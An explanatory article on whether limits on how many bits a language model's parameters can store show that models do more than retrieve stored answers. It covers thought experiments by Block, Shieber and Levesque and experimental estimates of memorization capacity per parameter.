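# Do storage limits show that language models are not lookup tables?

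## What does it mean to say that a language model only retrieves?

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which answer questions, write code and solve arithmetic problems. Researchers disagree about where the answers come from. Some describe the models as finding and reusing material from their training text. Others think training produces something closer to general procedures, which also work on problems that nobody has written down before. One argument in this dispute is based on the limited amount of information that a model can store. Evaluating it requires a few concepts from machine learning and some care with the word "retrieve", which people use in at least four senses.

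### Tokens, parameters and bits

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. A long series of multiplications and additions turns the input tokens into probabilities for the next token. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are the model's parameters, and large models have billions of them. Training sets the parameters, which then stay the same whatever a user types.

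In the main stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. The training software feeds the model a passage from a web page or a book, checks the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and changes the parameters slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this step over an enormous quantity of text. *SoK*, a survey of memorization in language models (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), describes two further stages, in which developers train the model on prompts paired with suitable responses and on ratings of its own answers. Training favors whatever raises the probability of the right token, which the model can do either by storing a passage or by learning the rule behind it.

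To answer a question, the model produces probabilities for the first token of the reply. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

The amount a model stores is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes 11 bits, because each answer can halve the options and 2¹¹ = 2,048. If each token in a 64-token string is picked at random from that vocabulary, the earlier tokens don't help predict the later ones, so the string takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

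The codelength of a piece of data is the number of bits needed to write it down using a model's predictions. It equals −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the data. For a random string of 64 tokens, a model that treats all 2,048 possible tokens as equally likely assigns a probability of 2⁻⁷⁰⁴, so the codelength is 704 bits. If developers then train the model on this one string until it gives each correct token a probability of one half, the codelength drops to 64 bits. The other 640 bits must now be stored in the parameters, because a random string has no pattern from which the model could work it out.

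Researchers use this reasoning to measure a model's capacity, the largest number of bits it can be trained to store about its training data. Dividing this by the number of parameters gives capacity in bits per parameter.

### Memorization and generalization

Ordinary text is not random, so a model that has learned the patterns of English gives a short codelength to many sentences that appear nowhere in its training data. A short codelength alone therefore doesn't prove that the model stored the sentence. For this reason, researchers distinguish memorization from generalization. Memorization is information that a model holds about particular training examples, beyond what the general pattern of the data would give. Generalization is correct behavior on inputs that were not in the training data.

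One way to tell memorization from generalization is to train a second model on the same data with a single record left out. If the first model can complete the record and the second cannot, the first has memorized it. If both can, the rest of the data was enough to complete it. Few people can afford to run this test on a large model, and the distinction is less sharp than the test suggests. Hartmann and colleagues define memorization only roughly, as learning that involves little generalization, and say that no clear boundary exists. In their examples, repeating a specific fact takes no generalization, imitating a person's writing style takes some, and writing a new story takes a lot.

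Their list of things that a model can memorize includes verbatim text, facts, ideas and algorithms. Algorithms complicate the debate because a model that has memorized one, such as the school method for long multiplication, could apply it to numbers that appear in no training document. It would then be both memorizing the method and generalizing to new numbers.

A correct answer also does not show whether the model retrieved it or worked it out. Suppose one training document states that a woman is a student of a certain professor, and another states that the professor teaches at a certain university. If someone asks the model where she studies and it names the university, it may have combined the two facts, repeated the answer from a third document it had stored, or guessed correctly.

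### Four claims under one word

The differences between the accounts that go by the name of retrieval show up best on a single problem:

*A crate holds 24 bottles. A shop receives 17 crates and sells 59 bottles. How many bottles are left?*

The answer is 24 × 17 − 59 = 349.

A lookup table has a separate entry for each input, with the answer beside it. If the model were a lookup table, it would store the whole text of the problem with the answer, 349. If the shop had received 18 crates instead, the model could not answer without another entry. With a two-digit number in each of the three places, this wording alone gives 90 × 90 × 90 = 729,000 problems, each needing its own entry. Covering the same problems with "boxes" in place of "crates" would double the size of the table.

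Nearest match is a looser kind of retrieval, in which the model finds the stored solved example most similar to the new problem and returns that example's answer. Every input gets a reply, but a new input gets the answer to a different problem. If the closest stored example is the same text with 95 bottles sold instead of 59, the model returns 313, the answer for 95. The method does well where similar inputs tend to have the same answer, as in sorting film reviews into favorable and unfavorable, and badly in arithmetic, where changing one digit changes the result.

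Template filling uses a stored pattern with open slots, such as *a [container] holds A [items]; a [place] receives B [containers] and sells C [items]; how many are left?* The pattern comes with a recipe for the answer, A × B − C. One template covers all 729,000 problems, as well as the ones about boxes and crates. Conversational software has used templates for sixty years. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot ELIZA turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping the pronouns and adding a stock phrase.

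However, ELIZA only had to copy words into its slots. The bottle problem also needs a calculation, and the template doesn't specify how to do it. The model must either store a second table, with 8,100 entries for the products of two-digit numbers and many more for the subtractions, or have some way to compute the answer. People who explain a model's arithmetic by templates often leave out this step. Templates are also rigid, so if two of the 17 crates arrive empty, the formula A × B − C gives the wrong result.

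The last claim is that the model combines many stored pieces, or small programs. One piece links "each holds" and "receives" to multiplication, another links "sells" to subtraction, a third removes the empty crates from the count, and others hold the times tables and the rule for carrying. Together they solve the altered problem, (17 − 2) × 24 − 59 = 301, even if no document contains those steps in that order.

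It is hard to say when retrieving stored pieces and combining them stops being only retrieval. A child who multiplies 24 by 17 on paper also recalls from memory that 4 × 7 = 28 and applies a carrying rule learned from a teacher, yet most people would say that the child calculates the answer. If the stored pieces are small enough and combine freely enough, "the model retrieves pieces and puts them together" describes the same events as "the model calculates". The remaining disagreement is about how large the pieces are and how freely they combine, which are empirical questions.

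### Who holds which claim

Almost nobody defends the claim that language models are lookup tables. It seems to appear mainly in casual talk and in rebuttals. The three critics whose phrases people quote most often on this subject each describe something other than a lookup table.

The most famous phrase is "stochastic parrot". *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a device for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that occurred in its training text, guided by statistics on which sequences tend to go together and with no regard to meaning. Stitching is a way of combining pieces, so the definition is closest to the fourth claim. It doesn't specify how long the sequences are, which matters because a model that stitches together whole sentences can write little that is new, while one that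 stitches together single words can write anything. The paper also discusses models that reproduce personal details from their training data, but it treats this as a privacy risk, not as an explanation of how models answer questions in general.

The most important part of the definition is its last words. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, regards language as a pairing of form and meaning, and she and her co-authors argue that training text supplies only the form. This is a claim about understanding, and counting bits does little to test it, because a model could store no sentences at all and still be a parrot in this sense. Newspapers tend to miss this distinction. The introduction to El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), an interview in Spanish, explains the metaphor as meaning that models repeat their training data probabilistically, which is much closer to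 storage than the 2021 paper's definition.

Bender's position did not change between 2021 and 2026. In the same interview she says that language models only manipulate form and imitate how people use language. Her encyclopedia article repeats the point, and a footnote there describes a model as modeling the distribution of word forms and repeatedly producing likely next words. She suggests that people who test the system then mistake this for reasoning. Her description no longer mentions stitching sequences together, so it is even less of a claim about stored text. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, also object to the word "reasoning" and prefer "probabilistic automation systems".

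Bender's co-authors may not all agree with her. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a line-by-line reading of the definition, calls the analogy "increasingly contested" and links to updates that Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell published this year. In the title of hers, Mitchell denies that AI is a stochastic parrot. Salvaggio's own version of the idea concerns intention and accountability, not storage.

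Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls what language models do "universal approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). He writes that a model reconstructs a completion word by word, whereas a database returns exact records. The model therefore cannot guarantee that it will reproduce a complete answer from memory. He also calls the models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model is an older technique that predicts each word from the few words before it, using counts of how often such sequences occur. He estimates that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, would be roughly a 3,001-gram model. The comparison cannot be literal, because a prompt of 3,000 tokens will almost never match anything in a table of past sequences. His phrase "mix and match" better describes his view, which falls somewhere between using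 templates and combining pieces.

Kambhampati's evidence comes from planning puzzles. In Blocks World, a standard test, the solver must list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. GPT-4 produced correct plans in 30% of cases. When his group disguised the names of the objects and actions, GPT-4's accuracy collapsed, but conventional planning programs still solved the puzzles easily. Changing the names should not affect a planner that works only from the rules, so the result is evidence against GPT-4 having a general planning procedure. It is weaker evidence about which kind of retrieval was at work, because templates and a half-learned procedure would fail in the same way if both were tied to familiar words.

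Kambhampati reserves "reasoning" for methods that can establish from first principles that an answer is correct. If extra training on planning examples improved a model's plans, he would say the training had turned planning into memory-based retrieval. By this definition, a model could answer many new problems correctly and still only retrieve. He concedes that it is hard to tell whether a system or a person is remembering a solution or finding it. For example, a job candidate who explains why manhole covers are round may have read the answer in a book of interview questions.

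The AI researcher François Chollet gives the account closest to stored programs in his October 2023 blog post *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*. He compares a language model to a database but lists two differences. The model stores its contents in a continuous space rather than as discrete entries, so a user can reach points in between and "retrieve from your database a lot more than you put into it". Besides facts, the model also holds programs, millions of them by his estimate, each of which transforms one piece of text into another. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite in the style of" are the key that finds the program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. For the bottle problem, the wording of the question would be the key and 24, 17 and 59 the inputs.

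Chollet bases his picture of a language model as a database of programs on word2vec, a 2013 program that represents words as lists of numbers. Its developers found that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a point close to "queen", though nobody had trained it to do this. Chollet argues that far larger models acquire far more elaborate operations in the same way. This is an argument from analogy, and he presents the database as one mental model among several. The picture explains why small changes of wording affect the answers, since a slightly different key retrieves a slightly different program. It also allows for errors, because a point between two good programs may be a useful new program or nonsense.

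Kambhampati wrote about GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2024, and Chollet wrote five months earlier, so their statements are evidence of what they thought about the models of that time, not about the systems of 2026. Even then, neither meant that a model stores one answer per question.

The argument from limited storage applies most directly to the claim that a model looks up stored answers. A model has a fixed number of parameters, and each can hold only a limited number of bits. According to the argument, if the model correctly answers more inputs than it has room to store answers for, it cannot be retrieving those answers.

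## What is the argument from limited storage, and where does it come from?

The storage argument applies to any system that answers questions from a fixed amount of memory. Philosophers and computer scientists worked it out on imaginary machines decades before ChatGPT. Applied to a language model, it has four premises:

1. There are N possible inputs of a certain kind, and the model answers a share *a* of them correctly.
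2. The model can store at most C bits.
3. If the model retrieves its answers, each stored answer takes up h bits of its own, and the model can only guess when it has stored nothing for an input.
4. Getting a share *a* right by storing answers and guessing the rest would take more than C bits.

Therefore, the model does not retrieve its answers.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 can be settled by measurement and arithmetic, but premise 3 is a claim about what retrieval is, and the conclusion depends on it.

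### The inequality

Suppose a table holds K answers of h bits each. It needs K × h bits, so a system with a capacity of C bits has room for at most C/h answers. A tester now picks a question at random, giving each of the N possible questions the same chance. The chance that the table holds the answer is K/N. In the other cases, a share of 1 − K/N, the system guesses, and its guesses are right at some rate g. Its accuracy is therefore at most

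K/N + (1 − K/N) × g.

By the same formula, a table needs at least N × (*a* − g)/(1 − g) answers to reach accuracy *a*.

The problem about the bottles has 729,000 versions in one wording. The largest answer is 99 × 99 − 10 = 9,791, so each answer fits in 14 bits and a complete table takes about 10.2 million bits, or 1.3 megabytes. A system with room for only one million bits could store 71,428 answers, a little under 10% of the total. If it guessed the rest correctly one time in a thousand, it would score at most 9.9%. If it scores 90% on a random sample, it must be doing something other than looking up stored answers, because a table would need about 9.2 million bits to score that high, nine times what the system has. Large language models have room for this table many times over, so the argument applies to them only when the input space is far larger.

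The formula counts the storage needed for a table's answers but not for its questions. A table that covers every question doesn't need to store them, because it can list the answers in order and use the numbers in the problem to find the right one. A partial table also has to record which questions it covers. Writing out one of 729,000 problems takes 20 bits, more than the answer itself. With 34 bits per entry, a million bits hold about 29,400 entries and cover 4% of the problems, compared with almost 10% in the formula. Better indexing reduces the extra storage, but the formula already assumes it is zero, so no table of the same size can beat the bound.

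The argument depends on choosing the questions at random, because people ask some questions far more often than others, and textbooks repeat the same examples. A small table of popular questions could do well on a test made of them, even if it covered almost none of the possible inputs.

The bound also assumes that each answer takes up its own storage. The bottle template stores no answers, so a system that uses it and can do the arithmetic has K = 0 and g = 1 in the formula. The bound on its accuracy is then 100%, which rules nothing out. The argument works only if g, the system's accuracy when it finds no stored answer, is close to that of blind guessing. A system that falls back on a good template isn't guessing, although it may still be retrieving the template.

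### Block's machine

The counting argument entered philosophy as an objection to a thought experiment. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Some philosophers and AI researchers concluded that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block tried to refute this by imagining a machine that has this capacity but, in his view, no intelligence.

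Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every series of sentences that people could type in an hour. They keep the series that read as conversations in which one party's replies make sense. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the judge's next message, it looks for conversations that start with all three sentences so far, and so on. In a second version, the programmers store a branching tree with one reply to each possible remark at each point, which avoids storing the same openings repeatedly.

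Block writes that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) has a glossary entry for it.

Block himself raises the objection that the list would be impossibly long. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's test might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a logically possible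 counterexample refutes a definition even if no one could build it.

Block adds that a smaller machine might be enough in practice. The judge could keep to Basic English, which has 850 words. The machine could also aim to do only as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads sentences. With these limits, the machine might need a fairly small number of trees plus a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. He admits that such tricks only postpone the explosion in the number of conversations, but thinks they might postpone it for long enough.

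This hybrid is a different kind of machine from the one with the complete list, and we can infer little about it from the arithmetic, because its tricks raise g. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues for distinguishing the two. Its first ground rule is that the table must be exhaustive and can't rely on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". The rule makes the thought experiment precise, but it also means that a proof against the exhaustive table doesn't rule out the hybrid.

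### Shieber's minute of conversation

Block used a table to argue that good behavior proves little about what happens inside a machine. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable but argues that no machine small enough to fit in the universe could work that way and pass the Turing test. Shieber also notes that Shannon and McCarthy had already described a machine with a stored response to every possible input in 1956.

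Nobody can test a machine on every possible input, so the storage argument has to infer from a sample of conversations how the machine would do on all of them. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red region. If 75 of 100 darts land in the red, the region probably covers more than half the board. Similarly, a machine that could reply sensibly to at most half of all possible conversations might still get three quarters of a random sample right by luck. The chance of this in a sample of k conversations is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The formula assumes independent random samples, but human judges choose their own questions. Shieber replies that a judge who chooses each question based on earlier answers can expose a machine faster than random sampling does.

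Shieber then estimates the most that any machine could store. According to quantum theory, a region smaller than about 10⁻³⁵ meters across cannot hold information, because probing it would take enough energy to collapse it into a black hole. Packing one bit into each region of that size gives 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic meter. He puts the Big Bang about 15 billion years ago, so light has had time to reach any one place from a volume of only about 10⁷⁹ cubic meters. The total is 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰.

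Each extra bit in a conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so a table of them would exceed the universe's storage capacity once the conversation reaches log₂ 10²⁰⁰ bits, or about 670. Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per character, so 670 bits is about 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words, or less than five minutes of talk. Shieber also uses a later result in physics, the holographic principle, which limits the information in a region by its surface area and lowers the universe's total to about 10¹²⁰ bits. He says this rules out Block's suggestion that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere and could hold the tapes in a space the size of a head.

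Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) shortens the limit further by counting the time information takes to travel through the machine. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he puts the longest test a memorizing machine could pass at a few seconds.

People who repeat the calculation often use a cruder count. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) counts (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ entries in a Blockhead for 100-word conversations with a 10,000-word vocabulary. Nearly all of those are strings of words that no one would ever type. By Shannon's estimate, 100 words of real English carry about 500 bits, which gives about 10¹⁵⁰ conversations. That is still far more than the 10¹²⁰ bits available, so the table still would not fit, but the two values of N differ by 250 orders of magnitude. In smaller input spaces, whether the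 inequality excludes a table could depend on an inflated N.

The same inference appears in work on the human mind. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) argues that the mind doesn't implement a lookup table, because human minds pass the Turing test and a lookup table can't in practice. People plainly store many words, facts and stock phrases and reuse them in conversation, and the argument doesn't show otherwise.

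Shieber claims to have answered Block's objection to the Turing test, but leaves open whether some other objection succeeds. He treats a ban on exponentially growing storage as a ban on memorization. This is right for a machine that memorizes whole conversations, but a machine that memorized phrases and used rules to join them could keep its storage small.

### Levesque's two books

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, moved the argument from conversation to arithmetic, where it is easier to say exactly what the stored material contains. *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (Levesque, 2009) responds to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows the instructions in a book and produces replies that Chinese speakers find natural. Searle concludes that the right behavior doesn't prove understanding,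 even if the man memorizes the book. Levesque objects that this conclusion depends on what the book is like, which Searle says little about.

Levesque therefore describes a Summation Room. A person inside who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then to the section given by the second, and so on, and at the end finds the sum, a number of up to 12 digits. Levesque takes it as obvious that this person is looking up sums rather than adding.

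Book A would have (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it cannot exist. A partial copy doesn't help. Levesque considers a table of 10²⁰ entries, about the most that anyone could build in 2009. The chance that it contains a random list is 10²⁰/10²⁰⁰ = 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is K/N in the inequality. Nearly all of the table's accuracy would therefore come from guessing, and even the best guess, a sum near 100 billion, would be right for only about one in 30 billion lists.

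Book B fits in a pamphlet. It has a table of 100 entries giving the sum of any two single digits, and four procedures:

- The first looks up two digits in the table.
- The second uses three lookups to add a single digit to a three-digit number.
- The third repeats this down a column of twenty digits.
- The fourth works through the ten columns from right to left, writes down the last digit of each total and carries the rest to the next column.

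A full sum takes 10 × 20 × 3 = 600 lookups. The table's 100 entries run only from 00 to 18, so each fits in five bits and the whole table takes 500 bits. With about a page of instructions, Book B gives the right answer for all 10²⁰⁰ lists.

Levesque argues that anyone who learns Book B has learned to add, even without knowing that the marks stand for numbers. Yet using Book B also involves retrieval, because the person looks something up at every step and never works out a single-digit sum. Size rules out Book A but is no evidence against Book B, which doesn't store answers to the questions people ask, only pieces that are used for every list.

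The amount of stored material can also vary widely without changing the method. In Levesque's paper, Book D uses a table of 100 × 100 entries and works on two columns at a time. Book C uses a device that holds all 10²⁰ sums of two ten-digit numbers, and the user consults it once for each number on the list. Levesque counts both as addition, in base 100 and in base 10¹⁰. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the same device would give the answer in one step, and he would not say that its user could add. His phrase "Size matters" refers to the size of the task relative to the table.

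In his view, Book A differs from the others in that it cannot be extended. One more page would adapt Book B to lists of any length, while Book A has no entry for a twenty-first number. Testing systems on longer inputs can distinguish some that the inequality cannot.

Levesque goes further, claiming that once lookup is impossible, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, process the pieces and combine the results, which is addition. This is plausible for a system that gets every list right, but weaker for one that gets 70% right or is right only when few columns carry. Such a system might use partial rules that nobody would call addition and still do better than any table.

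### The argument about language models

Block and Searle asked whether a machine that used a lookup table could be intelligent or understand anything. *Representation in large language models* (2025) asks instead whether language models use lookup tables. It notes that a lookup table cannot generalize to new inputs. To test whether a model can generalize, researchers must know which inputs were in its training data. The storage argument depends only on the size of the input space and the model's capacity, so researchers can use it even when developers keep their training data secret.

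An explicit version of the argument comes from an online discussion of why ChatGPT works so well. A commenter compares about one trillion tokens of training text with a model of at most 65 billion parameters. The commenter estimates that a table listing the next token after every stretch of 8,192 tokens in that text would take up 8,192 terabytes, while the model's parameters take up 260 gigabytes. The commenter concludes that the table won't fit in the model and that training has compressed the examples into general solutions.

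The N in this version is the number of positions in the training text, not the number of questions a user might ask. The estimate also makes the table larger than necessary, because each entry repeats the text before it, so the same trillion tokens appear thousands of times. At the one byte per token that the estimate implies, storing the text once takes one terabyte, about four times the size of the parameters, so most of the gap between the table and the parameters comes from this repetition.

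The commenter's example of a general solution is a template. The training text contains many requests for a program that prints "Hello world", "Bob is your uncle" or some other phrase, and the commenter thinks the model merges them into one pattern for printing whatever string the user gives. The storage arithmetic rules out a table of requests, but Chollet would still see this alternative as retrieving a stored program.

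The parameters take up 260 gigabytes in a file at 32 bits each, which is an upper limit on C. Training may fill only part of that space with information about the training text, and experiments are needed to find out how much.

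## How many bits of training data can one parameter store?

Most experimental estimates are between 2 and 4 bits per parameter, and a few are below 1. All are much smaller than the space a parameter takes up in a file. At 3.6 bits each, the 65 billion parameters in the online commenter's example would hold 234 billion bits of training data, or about 29 gigabytes, in a 260-gigabyte file.

### Random strings

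Morris and colleagues (2026), in *How much can language models memorize?*, ruled out generalization by training models on random 64-token strings, each containing 704 bits. The strings share no grammar or facts, so seeing a million of them doesn't help a model predict another. If a model can encode a training string in fewer than 704 bits, the reduction must therefore come from memorization.

The number of memorized bits in a string x is

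m(x) = max(0, 704 − ℓ(x)),

where ℓ(x) is the codelength of x. For data from another source, the 704 becomes −log₂ Q(x), where Q(x) is the probability that the source produces x. Nobody knows Q for English, which is why the experiment uses random tokens. Adding up m(x) over all the training strings gives the total, M.

This total gives a minimum for the information stored in the parameters, because no method can send random strings in fewer than 704 bits each on average. Suppose a trained model saves M bits on its training set. A sender could then transmit the parameters followed by the shortened strings, and a receiver with the same software could recover the whole set. Since this can't take fewer bits on average than sending the strings as they are, the parameters must carry at least M bits. The zero in the formula covers strings to which the model gives a codelength above 704 bits. The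 sender would transmit those unshortened and add one bit to every string to mark which form comes next.

A small training set doesn't reveal a model's limit, because the model may store all of it and have room left. Morris and colleagues therefore trained the same model on larger and larger sets. The total number of bits stored rose at first and then leveled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with one million parameters could store about 3.6 million bits, or about 5,100 strings of 704 bits each.

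The researchers trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in sizes from about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Each model trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings per step, and the researchers repeated the runs with five random seeds, which set the starting values. Memorization leveled off near 3.6 bits per parameter, and capacity grew roughly in proportion to the size of the model. Doubling the space for each parameter from 16 bits (in a format called bfloat16) to 32 bits raised capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Mathematicians can construct networks that store far more in each parameter, but ordinary training did not produce them in these experiments.

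Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the same method to a block of 197,000 trainable parameters attached to a small language model. Their totals after 128,000 training steps show what a plateau looks like:

| Strings in the training set | Bits in the set | Bits memorized | Average per string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.4 million | 620,000 | 303 |
| 4,096 | 2.9 million | 620,000 | 151 |
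| 8,192 | 5.8 million | 653,000 | 80 |

The training set became four times larger, but the total rose by only 5%. The highest value, 653,000 bits, comes to 3.3 bits per parameter. As a check, the group scored 1,024 random strings that were not in the training set. The saving on those stayed below a quarter of a bit per string, so the memorized bits were specific to the training strings.

The last column also shows that a model can store information about a string without being able to reproduce it. With 8,192 strings, the model saves 80 of the 704 bits in each, or 1.25 bits per token. If the saving is spread evenly, the probability of each correct token rises from 1 in 2,048 to about 1 in 860. The model could not reproduce any of the strings. A lookup table is only useful if it returns the complete answer, so measured capacity overstates how many exact answers a model could hold. This error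 makes the storage argument more cautious, because it gives the lookup table more room than it would have.

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained 550,000 parameters attached to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. These parameters stored 93% of the information in 1,600 strings, or 1.9 bits per parameter. When trained on 3,200 strings, they stored 54% of the information, or 2.2 bits per parameter. In this case, storage per parameter was therefore only about a seventh lower when the strings were stored almost exactly.

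Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model trained on them can use its parameters only for storage. On real text, Morris and colleagues found that memorization of particular examples declines once the training set exceeds the model's capacity. The 3.6 bits per parameter are what their models could be made to store, not what a chatbot stores after normal training.

### Facts about invented people

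Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a language model can store. They generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, giving each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. They chose every value at random except the city of work, so knowing one person's biography does not help with anyone else's.

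The number of bits in a biography depends on how many values each attribute can take. There are 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible birth dates, so a birth date takes 16.0 bits. There are also 200 birth cities (7.6 bits), 300 universities (8.2), 100 majors (6.6), 263 employers (8.0) and two possible pronouns (1 bit), for a total of 47.6 bits per person. The city of work adds no bits to a biography because it is always the city where the employer has its headquarters, which the model has to learn only once per employer.

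The model must also store which of the 160 million possible names belong to people in the data. By the paper's approximation, this takes log₂(160,000,000/N) bits per person for N people, or 7.3 bits if there are a million of them. Including these bits, a million biographies contain about 55 million bits.

A trained model usually recalls only some facts, or gives the right value a high probability that is still below 1. Allen-Zhu and Li proved a formula for the smallest number of bits that any model must hold to do as well as the trained one. They divide this by the number of parameters, so a model with 100 million parameters that must hold at least 220 million bits scores 2.2 bits per parameter. After enough training, models of many sizes and shapes all scored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, storing the million biographies takes a model with about 27 million parameters.

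In the main version of the data, the software wrote a new biography each time a person came up, choosing among 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffling the order. That allows 50⁶ × 6!, or about 11 trillion, biographies of the same person, so the model would hardly ever see the same one twice, and storing the text wouldn't have helped it much. Allen-Zhu and Li stress that the models don't memorize the facts word by word. In related experiments, they found that models could answer direct questions about such facts and, after further training, use them in tasks such as comparing two people's birthdays.

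This result casts doubt on the third premise of the storage argument, that each answer takes up its own bits. The 16 bits of a birth date are enough to answer "When was Anya Forger born?", "What is her birthday?" and any other phrasing of the question. Counting questions would treat these as separate inputs, though the model needs to store only one fact. Most people would still call answering from that stored fact retrieval.

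Allen-Zhu and Li predict that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than they believe English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. They estimate that those texts total about 20.5 billion words, so they are assuming less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. Storing the exact text would take several bits per word, by Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per character, so their prediction applies only to the facts in the texts.

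### What reduces the capacity for facts

A model stores 2 bits per parameter only if each fact appears about 1,000 times in training. When each fact appears 100 times, GPT-2 stores about 1 bit per parameter. Common facts easily pass the 1,000 threshold, since a single pass through Wikipedia might include that many mentions of Washington being the capital of the United States, but obscure facts may never reach it.

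Low-quality data has a larger effect. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on one token of biographies for every seven tokens of useless text. The capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when the model encountered each useful fact 100 times, by a factor of 3 at 300 encounters, and by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. Putting the same marker at the start of every useful text cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, though nobody told the model what the marker meant. They compare this to putting the domain name in front of each Wikipedia paragraph. The total space in the model didn't change between these runs, so what a model knows depends heavily on how developers choose and label its training text.

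They also tested quantization, which shrinks a finished model by rounding its parameters to fewer bits. Rounding to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, even in models that were already full. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. In principle, 4 bits are enough to store 2 bits of knowledge, so the rounding method must have destroyed information that depended on finer differences between the values.

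Many large models are mixtures of experts, which divide some of their layers into blocks called experts and use only a few experts for each token. A model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model. Estimates of how much such a model can store should therefore count all its parameters, not only the active ones.

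Some changes to the architecture affected storage less than expected. The models in all these experiments are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP layers process each token's position separately. With 1,000 encounters per fact, even models without MLP layers came close to 2 bits per parameter, although researchers often describe those layers as the place where a model keeps its facts. Differences appeared at 100 encounters, where the LLaMA and Mistral designs stored 1.3 times less than GPT-2. Allen-Zhu and Li traced this to the type of MLP layer those designs use.

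*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) reports that Lu and colleagues (2024) found that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size. They estimated that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. This is far more than the 7 billion parameters that Allen-Zhu and Li estimate would be enough for Wikipedia and textbooks. The two estimates cover different facts, since Wikidata lists many items that have no Wikipedia article. Also, 100 passes would be too little training in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

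### Adapters

Many developers adapt an existing model to a new task by training a small addition to it. LoRA, the method that Tan and colleagues studied most, freezes the original parameters. It adds the product of two much thinner grids of numbers to a grid of those parameters, and trains only the thin grids. The length of a thin grid's shorter side is called the rank. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, the smallest such addition has 2,000 numbers instead of a million. People publish these additions, called adapters, as separate files. Some are trained on clinical notes or customer conversations, and an adapter's capacity limits how much of that private data its file could reveal.

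Tan and colleagues first checked their method by training all 2.2 million parameters of a model. After 256,000 steps, the model stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues had found. A large adapter (rank 16) on the same model stored 3.40 bits per parameter, and a small one (rank 1) stored 2.39. Total capacity therefore grew faster than the number of parameters as adapter rank increased.

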